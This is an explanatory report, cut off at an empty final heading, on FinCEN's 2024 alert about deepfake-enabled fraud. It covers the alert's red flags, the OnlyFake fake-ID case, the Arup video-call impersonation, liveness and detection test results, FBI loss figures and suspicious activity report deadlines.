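# FinCEN's November 2024 alert on deepfake fraud against financial institutions

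## What the alert says and what force it has

On 13 November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, issued an alert about fraud that uses deepfake media, meaning realistic but inauthentic images, video, audio or text made with artificial intelligence. The six-page alert, FIN-2024-Alert004, addresses financial institutions, which in US law include brokerages and casinos as well as banks. FinCEN (2024) said it issued the alert because, since 2023, institutions had been filing more reports in which they suspected that criminals had used deepfakes against them or their customers. It described the schemes, listed nine warning signs ("red flags"), and asked institutions to include "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in related reports so that analysts could find them.

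### The reporting system behind it

The Treasury set up FinCEN on 25 April 1990, according to federal statute. FinCEN mainly collects reports from financial institutions, analyses them and gives investigators access to them. In its review of fiscal year 2025, it counted about 335,000 registered institutions and other filers, and 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies that can search their reports.

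Financial institutions must file reports under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). The name covers a 1970 statute on currency reporting and its later amendments, including the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The Treasury can use the BSA to require institutions to keep records and report activity that might point to money laundering, tax evasion or other crimes. Some reports are automatic, such as the one required whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

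Deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which is confidential, takes judgement. A bank must file one when completed or attempted transactions add up to $5,000 or more and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity, are meant to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or have no lawful purpose apparent from the facts it has. Because suspicion is enough, a bank does not have to prove that a face on a driver's licence is fake before it reports the person who submitted it.

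Banks must also verify each new customer's identity under the Customer Identification Program Rule, and they may do this by collecting an unexpired government document with a photograph, such as a passport. Their duties continue after the account is open. According to FinCEN, a bank must understand the purpose of the customer relationship, draw up a risk profile, watch for suspicious transactions and update its information where the risk calls for it. Other kinds of institution have somewhat different obligations. The alert is about what happens to these checks when a convincing fake image of a passport has become cheap to make.

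### Two kinds of scheme

In the first kind, criminals use false identities against the institution. They alter a real image or generate a new one to produce a driver's licence or passport. They may then combine the image with stolen or invented personal details to create a synthetic identity, a person who does not exist but whose details can pass a check. FinCEN found reports of criminals who had successfully opened accounts with identities that the institutions suspected AI had helped to produce. The criminals used these accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including bad checks, false unemployment claims and scams that trick customers into authorising payments. Other such accounts served as funnel accounts, which gather deposits from many places for a criminal network.

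The second kind is impersonation aimed at customers and employees. A scammer copies a relative's voice and claims to be in trouble, or poses as a company executive and tells someone in the finance department to send a large sum. FinCEN treated these as new versions of frauds it already knew well, including romance scams, the financial exploitation of older people, and business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive, supplier or lawyer to get an employee to send money.

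FinCEN listed its sources as BSA reports, open-source reporting, and information from law enforcement and other agencies. On false identities, it repeatedly refers to its own analysis of what institutions had filed. On impersonation, it writes more tentatively that criminals "may" target employees and have "reportedly" posed as executives, and its footnotes there cite other agencies' guidance, a Treasury report, and stories from CNN and CNBC. So the account of false identities is a finding from bank reports, while the account of impersonation is closer to a warning compiled from other sources. The warning could still be right, but the alert gives much less reason to think that FinCEN had seen impersonation in its own data.

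FinCEN said that reports of suspected deepfake fraud had increased, but it didn't give a count, a starting level, or an estimate of losses. The closest it came to a loss figure was a footnote citing a CNN story with $25 million in its headline. American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* noted that no data existed at the time to quantify what deepfakes were costing US banks and credit unions. Without a baseline, the increase might mean dozens of reports or thousands. Since the reports record suspicion, some of the increase may have come from bank staff who had started to look for deepfakes.

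FinCEN took its definition of deepfakes from the Department of Homeland Security, and that definition includes text. A customer profile written by a chatbot can therefore fall under the alert even if every photograph in the file is genuine. This makes any later count of cases under the alert harder to interpret.

### The nine red flags

Before it reaches the list, the alert recommends two practices that several of the red flags assume. One is multifactor authentication, which means asking for a second proof of identity on top of a password. The other is the live verification check, in which a customer confirms their identity remotely by audio or video in real time. The red flags, in FinCEN's order, are these:

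1. The customer's photo shows signs of alteration, or does not fit other details such as their date of birth.
2. The customer presents several identity documents that do not agree with each other.
3. During a live verification check, the customer uses a third-party webcam plugin, or tries to switch to another means of communication because of suspicious or excessive glitches.
4. The customer declines to use multifactor authentication.
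5. An image search or other open-source search matches the identity photo to an online gallery of AI-generated faces.
6. Deepfake detection software flags the customer's photo or video.
7. Detection software flags possible AI-generated text in the customer's profile or answers.
8. The customer's location or device data does not fit their identity documents.
9. A new or little-used account shows rapid transactions, large payments to risky payees such as gambling sites or digital asset exchanges, or many chargebacks or rejected payments.

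FinCEN cautioned that no single red flag is necessarily a sign of illicit activity, and told institutions to weigh the surrounding facts before deciding that a transaction is suspicious. This caution is needed because honest customers also travel with their phones and have webcams that fail.

The alert describes two kinds of scheme, but every item on the list concerns a customer who is opening or using an account, which leaves a real gap. None describes an employee on a video call with a fake chief financial officer, or a grandmother who gets a call asking for bail money from someone who sounds like her grandson. The ninth item might flag the account that receives the money, if that account is new, but by then the victim has already been deceived.

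Earlier in the alert, FinCEN also gives two shorter sets of indicators, which mostly overlap with the final list of nine. Only the earlier sets include coordinated activity among several similar accounts, and withdrawing money immediately after it arrives by routes that are hard to reverse, such as international transfers. A bank that copied only the final list into its procedures would omit both indicators.

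### Legal force

The alert creates no new legal duty. FinCEN "requests" the key term and attaches no penalty to leaving it out. On the page where it lists its alerts, FinCEN says more generally that institutions "may use" the information to improve their monitoring. The binding requirements come from the BSA and its regulations, which already required a bank to report a suspected $5,000 fraud before FinCEN issued the alert on 13 November 2024.

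The text of the alert requests the key term but does not require it. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm note, *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls*, separates this request from the long-standing, compulsory duty to report suspicious activity. Some of the coverage missed the distinction. Kennedy (2024), in *FinCEN Warns Financial Institutions of Rising Threat of Deepfake Fraud*, wrote on an identity-technology news site that institutions "are required to reference" the term, and called this a standardised reporting requirement.

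A bank still cannot safely ignore the alert. Davis Wright Tremaine advised institutions to build the red flags into how they take on customers, and mentioned the expectations of state and federal supervisors. The advice makes sense because a bank must report what it has "reason to suspect", and one that overlooked several published red flags in the same file will find it harder to argue that it had no such reason. Any penalty would be for breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, not for ignoring the alert itself. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties under the Act in fiscal 2025.

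The same law firm introduces the alert by citing section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. That section requires FinCEN to publish information on threat patterns and trends from BSA filings at least twice a year, as National Law Review's *Anti Money Laundering Act Update One Year* explains. It places no duty on banks. It is doubtful that an alert counts towards this requirement, because FinCEN's *Financial Trend Analyses* page ties section 6206 to those analyses, a separate series that counts and describes patterns in BSA reports on one subject. FinCEN defines an alert as a targeted description of a time-sensitive scheme, and has issued alerts only since 2020.

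FinCEN often follows an alert with a trend analysis, since the alert's key term marks the reports that analysts will want to count. American Banker expected the same here, citing FinCEN's February 2023 alert on check fraud linked to mail theft. FinCEN published its analysis of the resulting reports in September 2024.

### Origins and current status

The alert grew out of federal work on AI and a largely separate FinCEN study of identity fraud. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set out a government-wide policy on AI, and FinCEN took its definitions of artificial intelligence and generative AI from it. The Treasury responded to the order in March 2024 with a report on AI-related cybersecurity and fraud risks in financial services. FinCEN had published its identity study, a trend analysis of suspicious activity reports for 2021, in January 2024. It sorted the ways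 criminals exploit identity checks by stage: opening an account, logging in to it, and moving money. The alert cites that analysis for its account of identity fraud and for its definition of a synthetic identity. By April 2024 FinCEN was also warning institutions about counterfeit US passport cards, so forged documents were already a concern, and generative AI made them cheaper to produce.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the alert survived. It had taken definitions and policy context from the order, but the duties it relies on came from the BSA. FinCEN's list of key terms, last updated in July 2026, still includes "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" and does not mark the alert as rescinded. The same list marks two other alerts from 2024, both on violence by Israeli settlers in the West Bank, as rescinded from 29 January 2025.

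Inclusion on that list is only modest evidence that the alert is still in use, since the list also contains terms from 2009 about the bank bailout. FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding 2026* (2026), a reminder about investment scams that begin as online relationships, is better evidence because it refers institutions to the deepfake alert for filing instructions and key terms.

The rules beneath the alert are less settled. In October 2026, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described a set of rules from April and July as proposals. They would require banks to include FinCEN's national priorities in their risk assessments. Those priorities include both fraud and cybercrime, so the change would be unlikely to make banks pay less attention to deepfakes. On 17 November the banking regulator FDIC (2026) invited comments on a further FinCEN proposal, on customer due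 diligence. The three amendments described in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) all concern the people who own corporate customers, and would not change how banks check a photograph against a face. According to Otto's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (2026), an intruder got into some of FinCEN's systems later that month and the bureau took part of its network offline, but the filing site kept working.

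## Opening accounts with AI-generated identities

A bank that opens accounts online never meets most of its new customers. It receives a photograph of a driver's licence, some personal details and perhaps a selfie, and has to decide from these whether the applicant is real. If a criminal opens an account with a false identity, investigators trace the money to a customer who does not exist, or to a real person who has never heard of the account.

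FinCEN found that institutions often discovered the fakes when they re-examined a customer's original documents or investigated an account with suspicious transactions. Many of the fakes in FinCEN's data had therefore passed the first check. The data also omit fakes that passed and were never reviewed again, which may well be more convincing.

### OnlyFake

The best-documented supplier of such pictures is the website OnlyFake. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* revealed in February 2024, nine months before the alert, that the site was selling realistic photos of fake identity documents for $15 each. The journalists had it produce a photo of a California driver's licence that seemed to be lying on a carpet. They used another of its fakes to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. This single success shows that the method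 could work, but not how often it did. According to Antipov's (2026) Russian-language account of the case, *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, former OKX employees said that the exchange then tightened its checks.

The site's creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court in February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud with identity documents. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*), customers could order driver's licences for all fifty states, US passports, Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000. The site produced at least 10,000 fakes between about 2021 and 2024, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds.

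These figures are hard to reconcile. At $15 each, $1.2 million would pay for 80,000 documents, so perhaps the site made far more documents than prosecutors were able to count, or the cryptocurrency it took in payment had gained value. Even 80,000 over three years is far below the 20,000 a day that OnlyFake advertised.

It is also unclear how much of this involved AI, which the prosecutors' announcement does not mention. Nazarenko gave a fuller history to Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. He began by editing passports by hand, and a good one could take him a week. He then made templates, and later a website that filled them in with whatever details a customer wanted. Generative AI came after that, and Antipov reports that the team used it for faces and backgrounds. On this account, ordinary automation was much of the reason fakes became cheap, and AI made them look more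 like photographs. FinCEN's claim that generative AI lowered the cost and time of beating identity checks is therefore only partly right for OnlyFake. A bank employee looking at one of these licences would also struggle to tell whether it was a deepfake or a well-filled template.

The case provides much better evidence for the first half of the scheme FinCEN described than for the second. Prosecutors wrote that the fakes let customers get past identity checks and launder money, but their announcement does not trace any particular sum through an account opened with one. The most specific allegation about users is that North Korean IT workers used OnlyFake's documents to register on freelance and payment sites under false names. According to Antipov, a panel of United Nations experts made this allegation when it wrote to OnlyFake in February 2024. Nazarenko withdrew his earnings through an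 exchange account in his own name.

OnlyFake's creator faced up to fifteen years in prison. In June 2026 the judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, Law360 reported in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. By then the site had imitators, and the market for digital fakes has continued without it.

### Ghost students

FinCEN cited the deepfake alert again in July 2026, in an alert on fraud against federal student aid. The aid programmes award more than $120 billion a year to about 13 million students. A college deducts tuition and fees from a student's award and pays the student the rest as a refund (FinCEN, 2026). A fraud ring can therefore enrol a "ghost student" under a stolen identity, often at a college with open admissions and online courses, and collect the refund. The ring may use AI to produce documents that mix stolen details with fabricated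 ones. It may also have a chatbot do the coursework, since a student must stay enrolled for 60 per cent of the term to keep the full refund. The people whose identities it stole, some of them children, may learn of the fraud only when they find they owe student loans.

The ring also needs somewhere to receive the money. Sometimes a single account receives several refunds meant for different people, which a bank can spot fairly easily. More sophisticated rings pay criminal brokers to open many accounts online, so that each account receives only one applicant's refund. Law enforcement calls this the "one-to-one" model. Each account looks like an ordinary student's, but the ring needs many more of them, which makes a cheap supply of false identities more valuable.

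There is little evidence that AI is driving these schemes. FinCEN wrote that fraudsters "may" use AI, but it did not mention AI in describing the two convictions it covered at length. Both involved "straw students", real people who knowingly lent their identities, in schemes that began in about 2006 and 2016.

### Live checks and second factors

The main reason for the live verification check is that still images, such as those OnlyFake sold, cannot be used to respond to live prompts. FinCEN recommended the check but conceded that criminals may be able to respond to the prompts, or may have tools that generate synthetic audio and video responses. It expected some of these responses to contain inconsistencies, and some criminals to try to avoid the check altogether.

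The third red flag covers two ways a customer might evade a live verification check. A third-party webcam plugin can let a customer show a prerecorded video instead of the live camera feed. A customer who complains of repeated glitches and asks to continue by some other means may be trying to get off camera before the deception fails. But many honest people have webcam software installed for work, and many have trouble with video checks.

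How often "liveness" checks reject genuine customers depends partly on the lighting. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial systems that judge whether a camera is pointed at a live person or at a print, screen or mask. They had 634 volunteers take selfies on three models of phone, and counted how often each system mistook a genuine person for an attack. The vendors had set their systems to target a 1% error rate. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine kept errors below 3% on every phone. Only four did so when volunteers followed on-screen instructions alone, and one did so in dim light. One system that had made no errors in office light rejected 66% of genuine users in dim light on one phone, and 4% on another.

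A customer applying from a dark room may fail the live identity check several times through no fault of their own, and may reasonably ask to complete it by phone instead. The red flag for technical glitches is therefore weak evidence of fraud unless there are other warning signs.

The study measured only errors against honest users. The best evidence on impostors comes from the Department of Homeland Security, whose testing programme FinCEN mentioned in the alert. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the programme's first round, in which 660 people took part and testers made more than 1,200 attacks on 21 liveness systems. Four systems stopped every attack. On attacks with screens and printouts, the median error rate was 2% and the worst was 88%. The six "active" systems, which made users do something such as blink or move their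 head, wrongly rejected 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, so these checks are more likely to make an honest customer look evasive if the customer is older.

The department ran a second round in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of six active systems met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of twelve passive systems did. Passive systems judge an image without asking the user to do anything. The one that met the standard accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The active system that stopped every attack rejected about 6% of genuine users.

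Good software can therefore stop most of these attacks, but a bank can't assume that the software it bought is good. The tests also cover only attacks in which someone puts a false face in front of a camera. A webcam plugin replaces the camera's picture altogether, so a system could score well in these tests and still miss the substitution. This is a good reason for a bank to look for the plugin itself.

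FinCEN's other recommendation, multifactor authentication, protects a real customer from someone who has stolen their password. A code sent to a phone shows that the person logging in has the phone that the customer registered. It does much less against a criminal who invented the customer, because the criminal registered the phone too. Passing the check therefore proves little about identity. Declining it also proves little, because the customer may share a phone with a spouse, be travelling where texts don't arrive, or not want to give a bank their number.

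### Visible flaws and mismatched documents

Several red flags depend on staff noticing something wrong with the photograph or the documents. Of these, visual signs of alteration are the least likely to remain useful, because each improvement in image generators removes some of the flaws that staff have learned to look for. FinCEN wrote in 2024 that people often find AI output hard to distinguish from the real thing.

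A match between an identity photo and an online gallery of AI-made faces is much stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a passport to carry such a face. But the search only finds faces that are already online. It will miss one that a criminal has newly generated, so a bank should take little reassurance from finding no match.

Contradictions don't depend on image quality in the same way. A flawless portrait of a 25-year-old still does not fit a birth date in 1950, and two perfect documents can still give different addresses. But these flags catch careless mistakes, and they may become less effective because a service that fills in every document from one table of data, as OnlyFake could, will make fewer mistakes than someone typing each by hand. Honest customers also produce contradictions when they marry and change their names, move house before renewing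 a licence, or look young for their age.

### Detection software and false alarms

Homeland Security's 2025 tests give some reason to doubt that software can catch the flaws people miss. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on seven systems that check whether an identity document is genuine. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many real documents. One system rejected more than 97% of real documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes. Another rejected only 0.6% of real documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Biometric Update does not say whether any of the fakes were AI-made, so these error rates are for document checking in general, not deepfakes specifically.

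Software that compares a selfie with the photo on a document did better, with ten of 16 systems meeting all of the department's minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A match shows only that the two pictures are of the same face, so it doesn't help detect a false document.

The flag for AI-generated text is probably the weakest on FinCEN's list. FinCEN gave no error rate for the detection software, and a customer's profile may contain only a few words to analyze. Even a perfect detector would show only that a chatbot wrote the answer, and a legitimate customer might well use one because they are applying in a second language or dislike filling out forms.

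Even an accurate detector can flag more real customers than fakes when fakes are rare. In a hypothetical case, a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 500 are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real customers. It therefore catches 475 fakes and misses 25, but it also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 real customers. Only about 19% of the 2,465 applicants it flags are fake.

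Real products can do worse than this on the same applicants. Microblink, a company whose document checker took part in the 2025 tests, reports that the checker accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, which are good results for that test. At those rates, the checker would catch about 496 of the imaginary bank's 500 fakes but also flag about 3,134 real customers, so fewer than 14% of the flagged applicants would be fake.

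This is why it makes sense for FinCEN to want flags weighed together. Suppose a bank using the first detector also checks for a second flag, such as a device in the wrong country, that appears for 60% of fakes and 10% of real customers. If the two flags are otherwise unrelated, 285 fakes and 199 real customers will show both. Fakes make up about 59% of this group, compared with 19% of everyone the detector flagged. The bank can investigate this group first, but it would be a mistake to clear everyone else, because 190 of the fakes that the detector caught do not show the second flag.

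The calculation also depends on the flags being unrelated, which they often are not. A customer using an old phone with a poor camera might submit a photo that looks altered and then fail the live check. A bank that treated these as two separate warnings would count the same camera problem twice.

### Devices, locations and transactions

Better image generators don't hide that one phone opened forty accounts, or that money left an account an hour after it arrived, so red flags based on devices, locations and payments should stay useful longer than those based on pictures. FinCEN's later student aid alert is consistent with this, since none of its nine red flags concerns the appearance of a document. They cover who is receiving refunds, how fast the money moves on, and whether several accounts share a device or an internet address.

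Criminals also adapt to these flags. In the one-to-one model, they send each student's refund to a separate account, which avoids the most obvious pattern of several students' refunds arriving in one account. The remaining pattern is a group of accounts that were opened online within a short time and each receive a single refund. FinCEN included this pattern among the student aid flags, but a bank will see it only if it compares accounts with one another. The closing list in the deepfake alert omits this kind of coordinated activity.

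Honest customers trigger these flags too. Students in the same house share an internet connection, people open accounts while abroad, and a new customer may move their savings straight to a digital asset exchange because that is why they wanted the account.

A bank can examine a customer's device and location when the customer applies, but it can't examine transactions until the account has some. By the time a new account shows rapid payments to a gambling site, it may already have received and passed on the proceeds of another fraud. Transaction evidence depends least on image quality but often arrives last, so a bank that waits for it will sometimes report a loss it could have prevented.

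## Impersonating executives and relatives

A scammer who poses as an executive or a relative persuades a real customer to send the money, so there is no need to fool the bank about who the customer is. FinCEN's best-known example was a CNN story, cited in the alert's footnotes, about a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out about $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The worker's employer turned out to be Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm.

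### The Arup case

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The South China Morning Post reported that the sender asked for a secret transaction. The employee dismissed the message as a phishing email, according to a police account in the AI Incident Database, but the messages continued and led to a video conference. The employee put the doubts aside because the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues, but police told the broadcaster RTHK (2024) that all of them were fake.

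The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, reports that the police believed the scammers had prepared the video in advance from public clips of the officer, although some accounts of the case, including one in ETC Journal (2025), call the meeting a real-time deepfake. The scammers asked the employee to give an introduction but never held a conversation. The fake officer gave orders and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the scammers sent the remaining instructions by instant message. An unexpected question would probably have exposed the recording. The scammers stole $25 million without a live deepfake meeting, so the case shows little about whether criminals could run one in early 2024.

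Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or US$25.6 million. Dezeen reported that the fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with headquarters. Police heard about it on 29 January, after all the money had gone. They had made no arrests when Hong Kong Free Press (2024) covered the case a week later, and were still investigating in June. In August 2025 ETC Journal wrote that nobody had publicly identified the culprits. There seem to be no public reports of arrests or recovered money since then.

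A similar fraud in Singapore ended better. *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) describes a victim who joined a Zoom call with a deepfaked chief executive on 25 March 2025. The next day the victim sent more than US$499,000 to a money mule account (one that moves money for criminals), and the scammers transferred nearly all of it to Hong Kong. The victim became suspicious on 27 March, when the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million, and by the 28th Singapore police were working with their Hong Kong counterparts. The $670,000 they recovered, apparently in Singapore dollars, is roughly the whole payment. Arup's employee sent money for about a week before anyone raised the alarm, which may largely explain the different outcome.

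### A relative's voice

The family emergency scam is older and simpler. The US Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes the usual version, the "grandparent scam", in which a caller says that a grandchild has been in a car crash or some other trouble, is under arrest, and needs money for bail or a lawyer. In March 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against 25 Canadians accused of running such a scam from call centres around Montréal. Supposed bail bondsmen went to the victims' homes to collect the cash.

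The Treasury does not mention cloned voices in that case, and the scam does not depend on them. But a clone makes the caller easier to believe, because a grandmother can no longer count on a stranger sounding different from her grandson. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, warns that scammers are extending the method to other relatives and close friends.

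The Arup scammers had to imitate several people and keep an employee following their instructions for a week, whereas a family emergency scam may need only one frightening phone call. The victim usually loses far less than a company would, but has no finance department to consult. If a courier collects the cash, there is also no receiving account to examine, so a bank can see only that a customer made an unusual withdrawal.

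### What the red flags would have caught

If Arup's bank had applied FinCEN's red flags, it would have found almost nothing. The employee worked for Arup and did not need a false passport. Multifactor authentication would have correctly confirmed that the right person was logging in. Detection software might have recognised the fake chief financial officer, but the bank was not in the meeting, and FinCEN's flag concerns the customer's own photo or video. Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems, so there was no intrusion to detect either.

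A perfect identity check would stop someone from opening an account with a false identity, but it would not stop a payment that an impersonator has tricked someone into making, because the person making the payment is authorized to make it.

Only the flag for new or little-used accounts might have helped. Arup's five payees received about US$5 million each on average, which a bank ought to notice in an account opened last month, but it is not clear that those accounts were new. Criminals can also use an honest person's account, which may have been open for years. The FBI reports that in March 2025 an older person in Missouri, while trying to pay for a property, sent more than $1.3 million to the wrong account after receiving a fraudulent email. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

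The FBI got the Missouri money frozen, and in April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the payment. The FBI does not link either fraud to AI. But the banks stopped the Oregon payment because of what they knew about the receiving account, so this would have worked equally well if a deepfake had requested the payment.

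### Stopping an authorised payment

The simplest defence is to call the supposed sender back on a number the employee already has. Hong Kong's police recommend a phone call when a friend or relative asks for money by video or recording. They also suggest asking the person on a video call to turn their head. That would have worked against the recording used to deceive Arup's employee but may not work against better software, whereas calling back does not depend on spotting a flaw in the image. The employee uncovered the fraud by doing something very similar to calling back, but only after making 15 payments.

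A company can also require a second person to approve large transfers. That person has to check independently, since a colleague who attended the same fake meeting would probably approve the payment too. The rule also has to cover top executives. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) reported in October that a chief executive had transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition, more than Arup lost. The scammers had posed as the chairman on WhatsApp, which may not require a deepfake.

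Banks can help by delaying large payments to new recipients. This can also hold up legitimate payments, because companies do make urgent and confidential acquisitions. A delay achieves little unless someone uses the time to check the request. Arup's employee, for example, had about a week between the first transfer and the last.

Once a victim has sent money, speed matters most. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 incidents and secured $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. That is a good success rate, but the $1.16 billion was less than 6% of the losses people reported to the FBI that year. FinCEN's Rapid Response Team helps when the money has gone abroad.

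FinCEN could fairly reply that it never meant the nine red flags to cover these schemes alone. A bank doesn't need to know whether a voice was cloned to question why an 80-year-old is suddenly withdrawing her savings. The alert's footnotes refer to FinCEN's separate publications on email compromise (2019), elder financial exploitation (2022) and investment scams that begin with a long online courtship (2023). The alert also asks banks to add the key terms for those schemes to their reports.

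This answer works for a bank that uses all four documents together, but less well for one that turns to the deepfake alert for a list of deepfake warning signs, as the list's title suggests it can. The email advisory is also more than four years older than the Arup call. FinCEN could have added one line about a customer who makes an unusual transfer after an urgent, confidential video call with an executive.

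### How much fraud involves AI

The Treasury's March 2026 assessment has a special section on AI in fraud, with little new measurement. Its account of deepfaked identity documents cites FinCEN's 2024 alert and repeats the alert's findings, so it does not independently confirm them. The section's only count is of the more than 9,000 complaints involving AI that the FBI received in the first seven months of 2025.

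In April 2026, the FBI published figures for the full year. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) described the AI section in which they appeared as the first in the complaint centre's 25-year history. People filed 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds and reported losses of nearly $21 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | All losses | AI-related losses |
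|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.0 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Confidence and romance scams | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |

Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses, while the impersonations that attract the most attention account for very little. Email compromise involving AI cost $30 million, so a single American case as large as the Arup fraud would have nearly doubled that category's total for the year. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, its name for family emergency scams, at just over $5 million, but does not make clear whether all of them involved a cloned voice.

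Complaints also appear to have risen sharply within the year. If about 9,000 came in the first seven months, roughly 13,000 came in the last five, and the monthly rate doubled from about 1,300 to about 2,700. Criminals may have used AI more, but victims may also have become quicker to mention it, and the FBI can revise a complaint's labels after it arrives. The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier year to compare.

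The FBI applies this label when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence, so these numbers can include scams that didn't use it. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading platform" could count, even if the platform was only a web page and the scammer typed every message by hand. So could someone who wrongly assumed that a persuasive voice was cloned. Including such cases pushes the count up.

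Other factors lower the AI-related figure. A victim fully fooled by a cloned voice has no reason to mention AI, so the most successful deepfakes may be the least likely to be counted. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. That might mean that scammers use AI less against older people, or that older people are less likely to suspect it. Many victims also never report the fraud. The Treasury cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate that Americans may have lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, compared with $12.7 billion in reported losses.

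Big cases can be missing too. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) lists companies, hospitals and banks among the alleged victims of one deepfake fraud. The sum is probably in Australian dollars, but even then it is several times the FBI's figure for AI-related email compromise in 2025. Some of the losses may have occurred in other years or outside the United States.

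Investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total, but only $632 million of that had a reported link to AI. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

Attempts to correct for unreported crime do not settle how much AI fraud costs. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that online crime cost $148.2 billion in 2025, of which $6.3 billion was AI-enabled, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same factor. This assumes that victims of AI fraud report it about as often as other victims do, but nobody knows whether that is true.

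Forecasts from firms that sell deepfake detection need even more caution. A firm that counts what its own software flags will include false alarms and failed attempts, and its total will grow whenever it signs up new clients. It also has an interest in reporting a high number. Growth rates are especially unreliable when the starting figure is small. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator cited an unnamed study that had reportedly found a ten-fold annual increase in deepfake scams in the city. The police, who had kept separate statistics since 2023, had received only three cases of deepfake fraud. A later reply from the Hong Kong Government implies that they received only one more between June and November. A ten-fold annual increase could not continue for long, since it would turn three cases into 3 million within six years in a city of about 7.5 million people.

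## Reporting a suspected deepfake, and what the reports show

### From a photo to a filing

In an invented case, a bank opens an account online on 2 March for a man whose driver's licence looks fine. On 6 April the account receives $46,000 from a building company, and within an hour the customer sends $44,500 of it to a digital asset exchange. The company's bank calls the next day to say that an employee was tricked into paying a fake supplier's invoice. Staff at the first bank run the licence photo from the customer's file through an image search, and on 8 April they find the same face in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits.

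The bank now has to file a SAR. The payment is far above the $5,000 threshold. (For money services businesses, which include many crypto exchanges, the threshold is generally $2,000.)

FinCEN's regulation gives a bank 30 calendar days to file a report, starting on the day it first detects facts that may call for one. If the bank has not identified a suspect on the day of detection, it may take up to 30 more days to look for one, but it must file by day 60. If the count starts at the photo match, the deadlines are 8 May and 7 June. A careful bank would count from 7 April, because the phone call had already given it reason to suspect fraud.

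The longer deadline is hard to apply when the customer is invented. The bank has a name, a birth date and a face, but perhaps none of them belongs to a real person, so it could argue that it has no suspect. It gains little by waiting, though, because its best leads are the phone number and device the customer used, and these become less useful with time.

A SAR does not freeze or recall a payment, and even a 30-day filing deadline is slow when the money left within an hour. The regulation therefore requires banks to telephone law enforcement at once about anything that needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme. The bank should also call the exchange, which may still hold the funds.

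The bank may not tell the customer or the building company that it has filed a SAR, because the ban on disclosure covers everyone involved in the transaction. It can close the account, but it can't give the report as the reason. Federal law protects the bank and its staff from civil liability for making the report, which matters if the customer turns out to be a real man whose photograph only looked fake.

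### What to write

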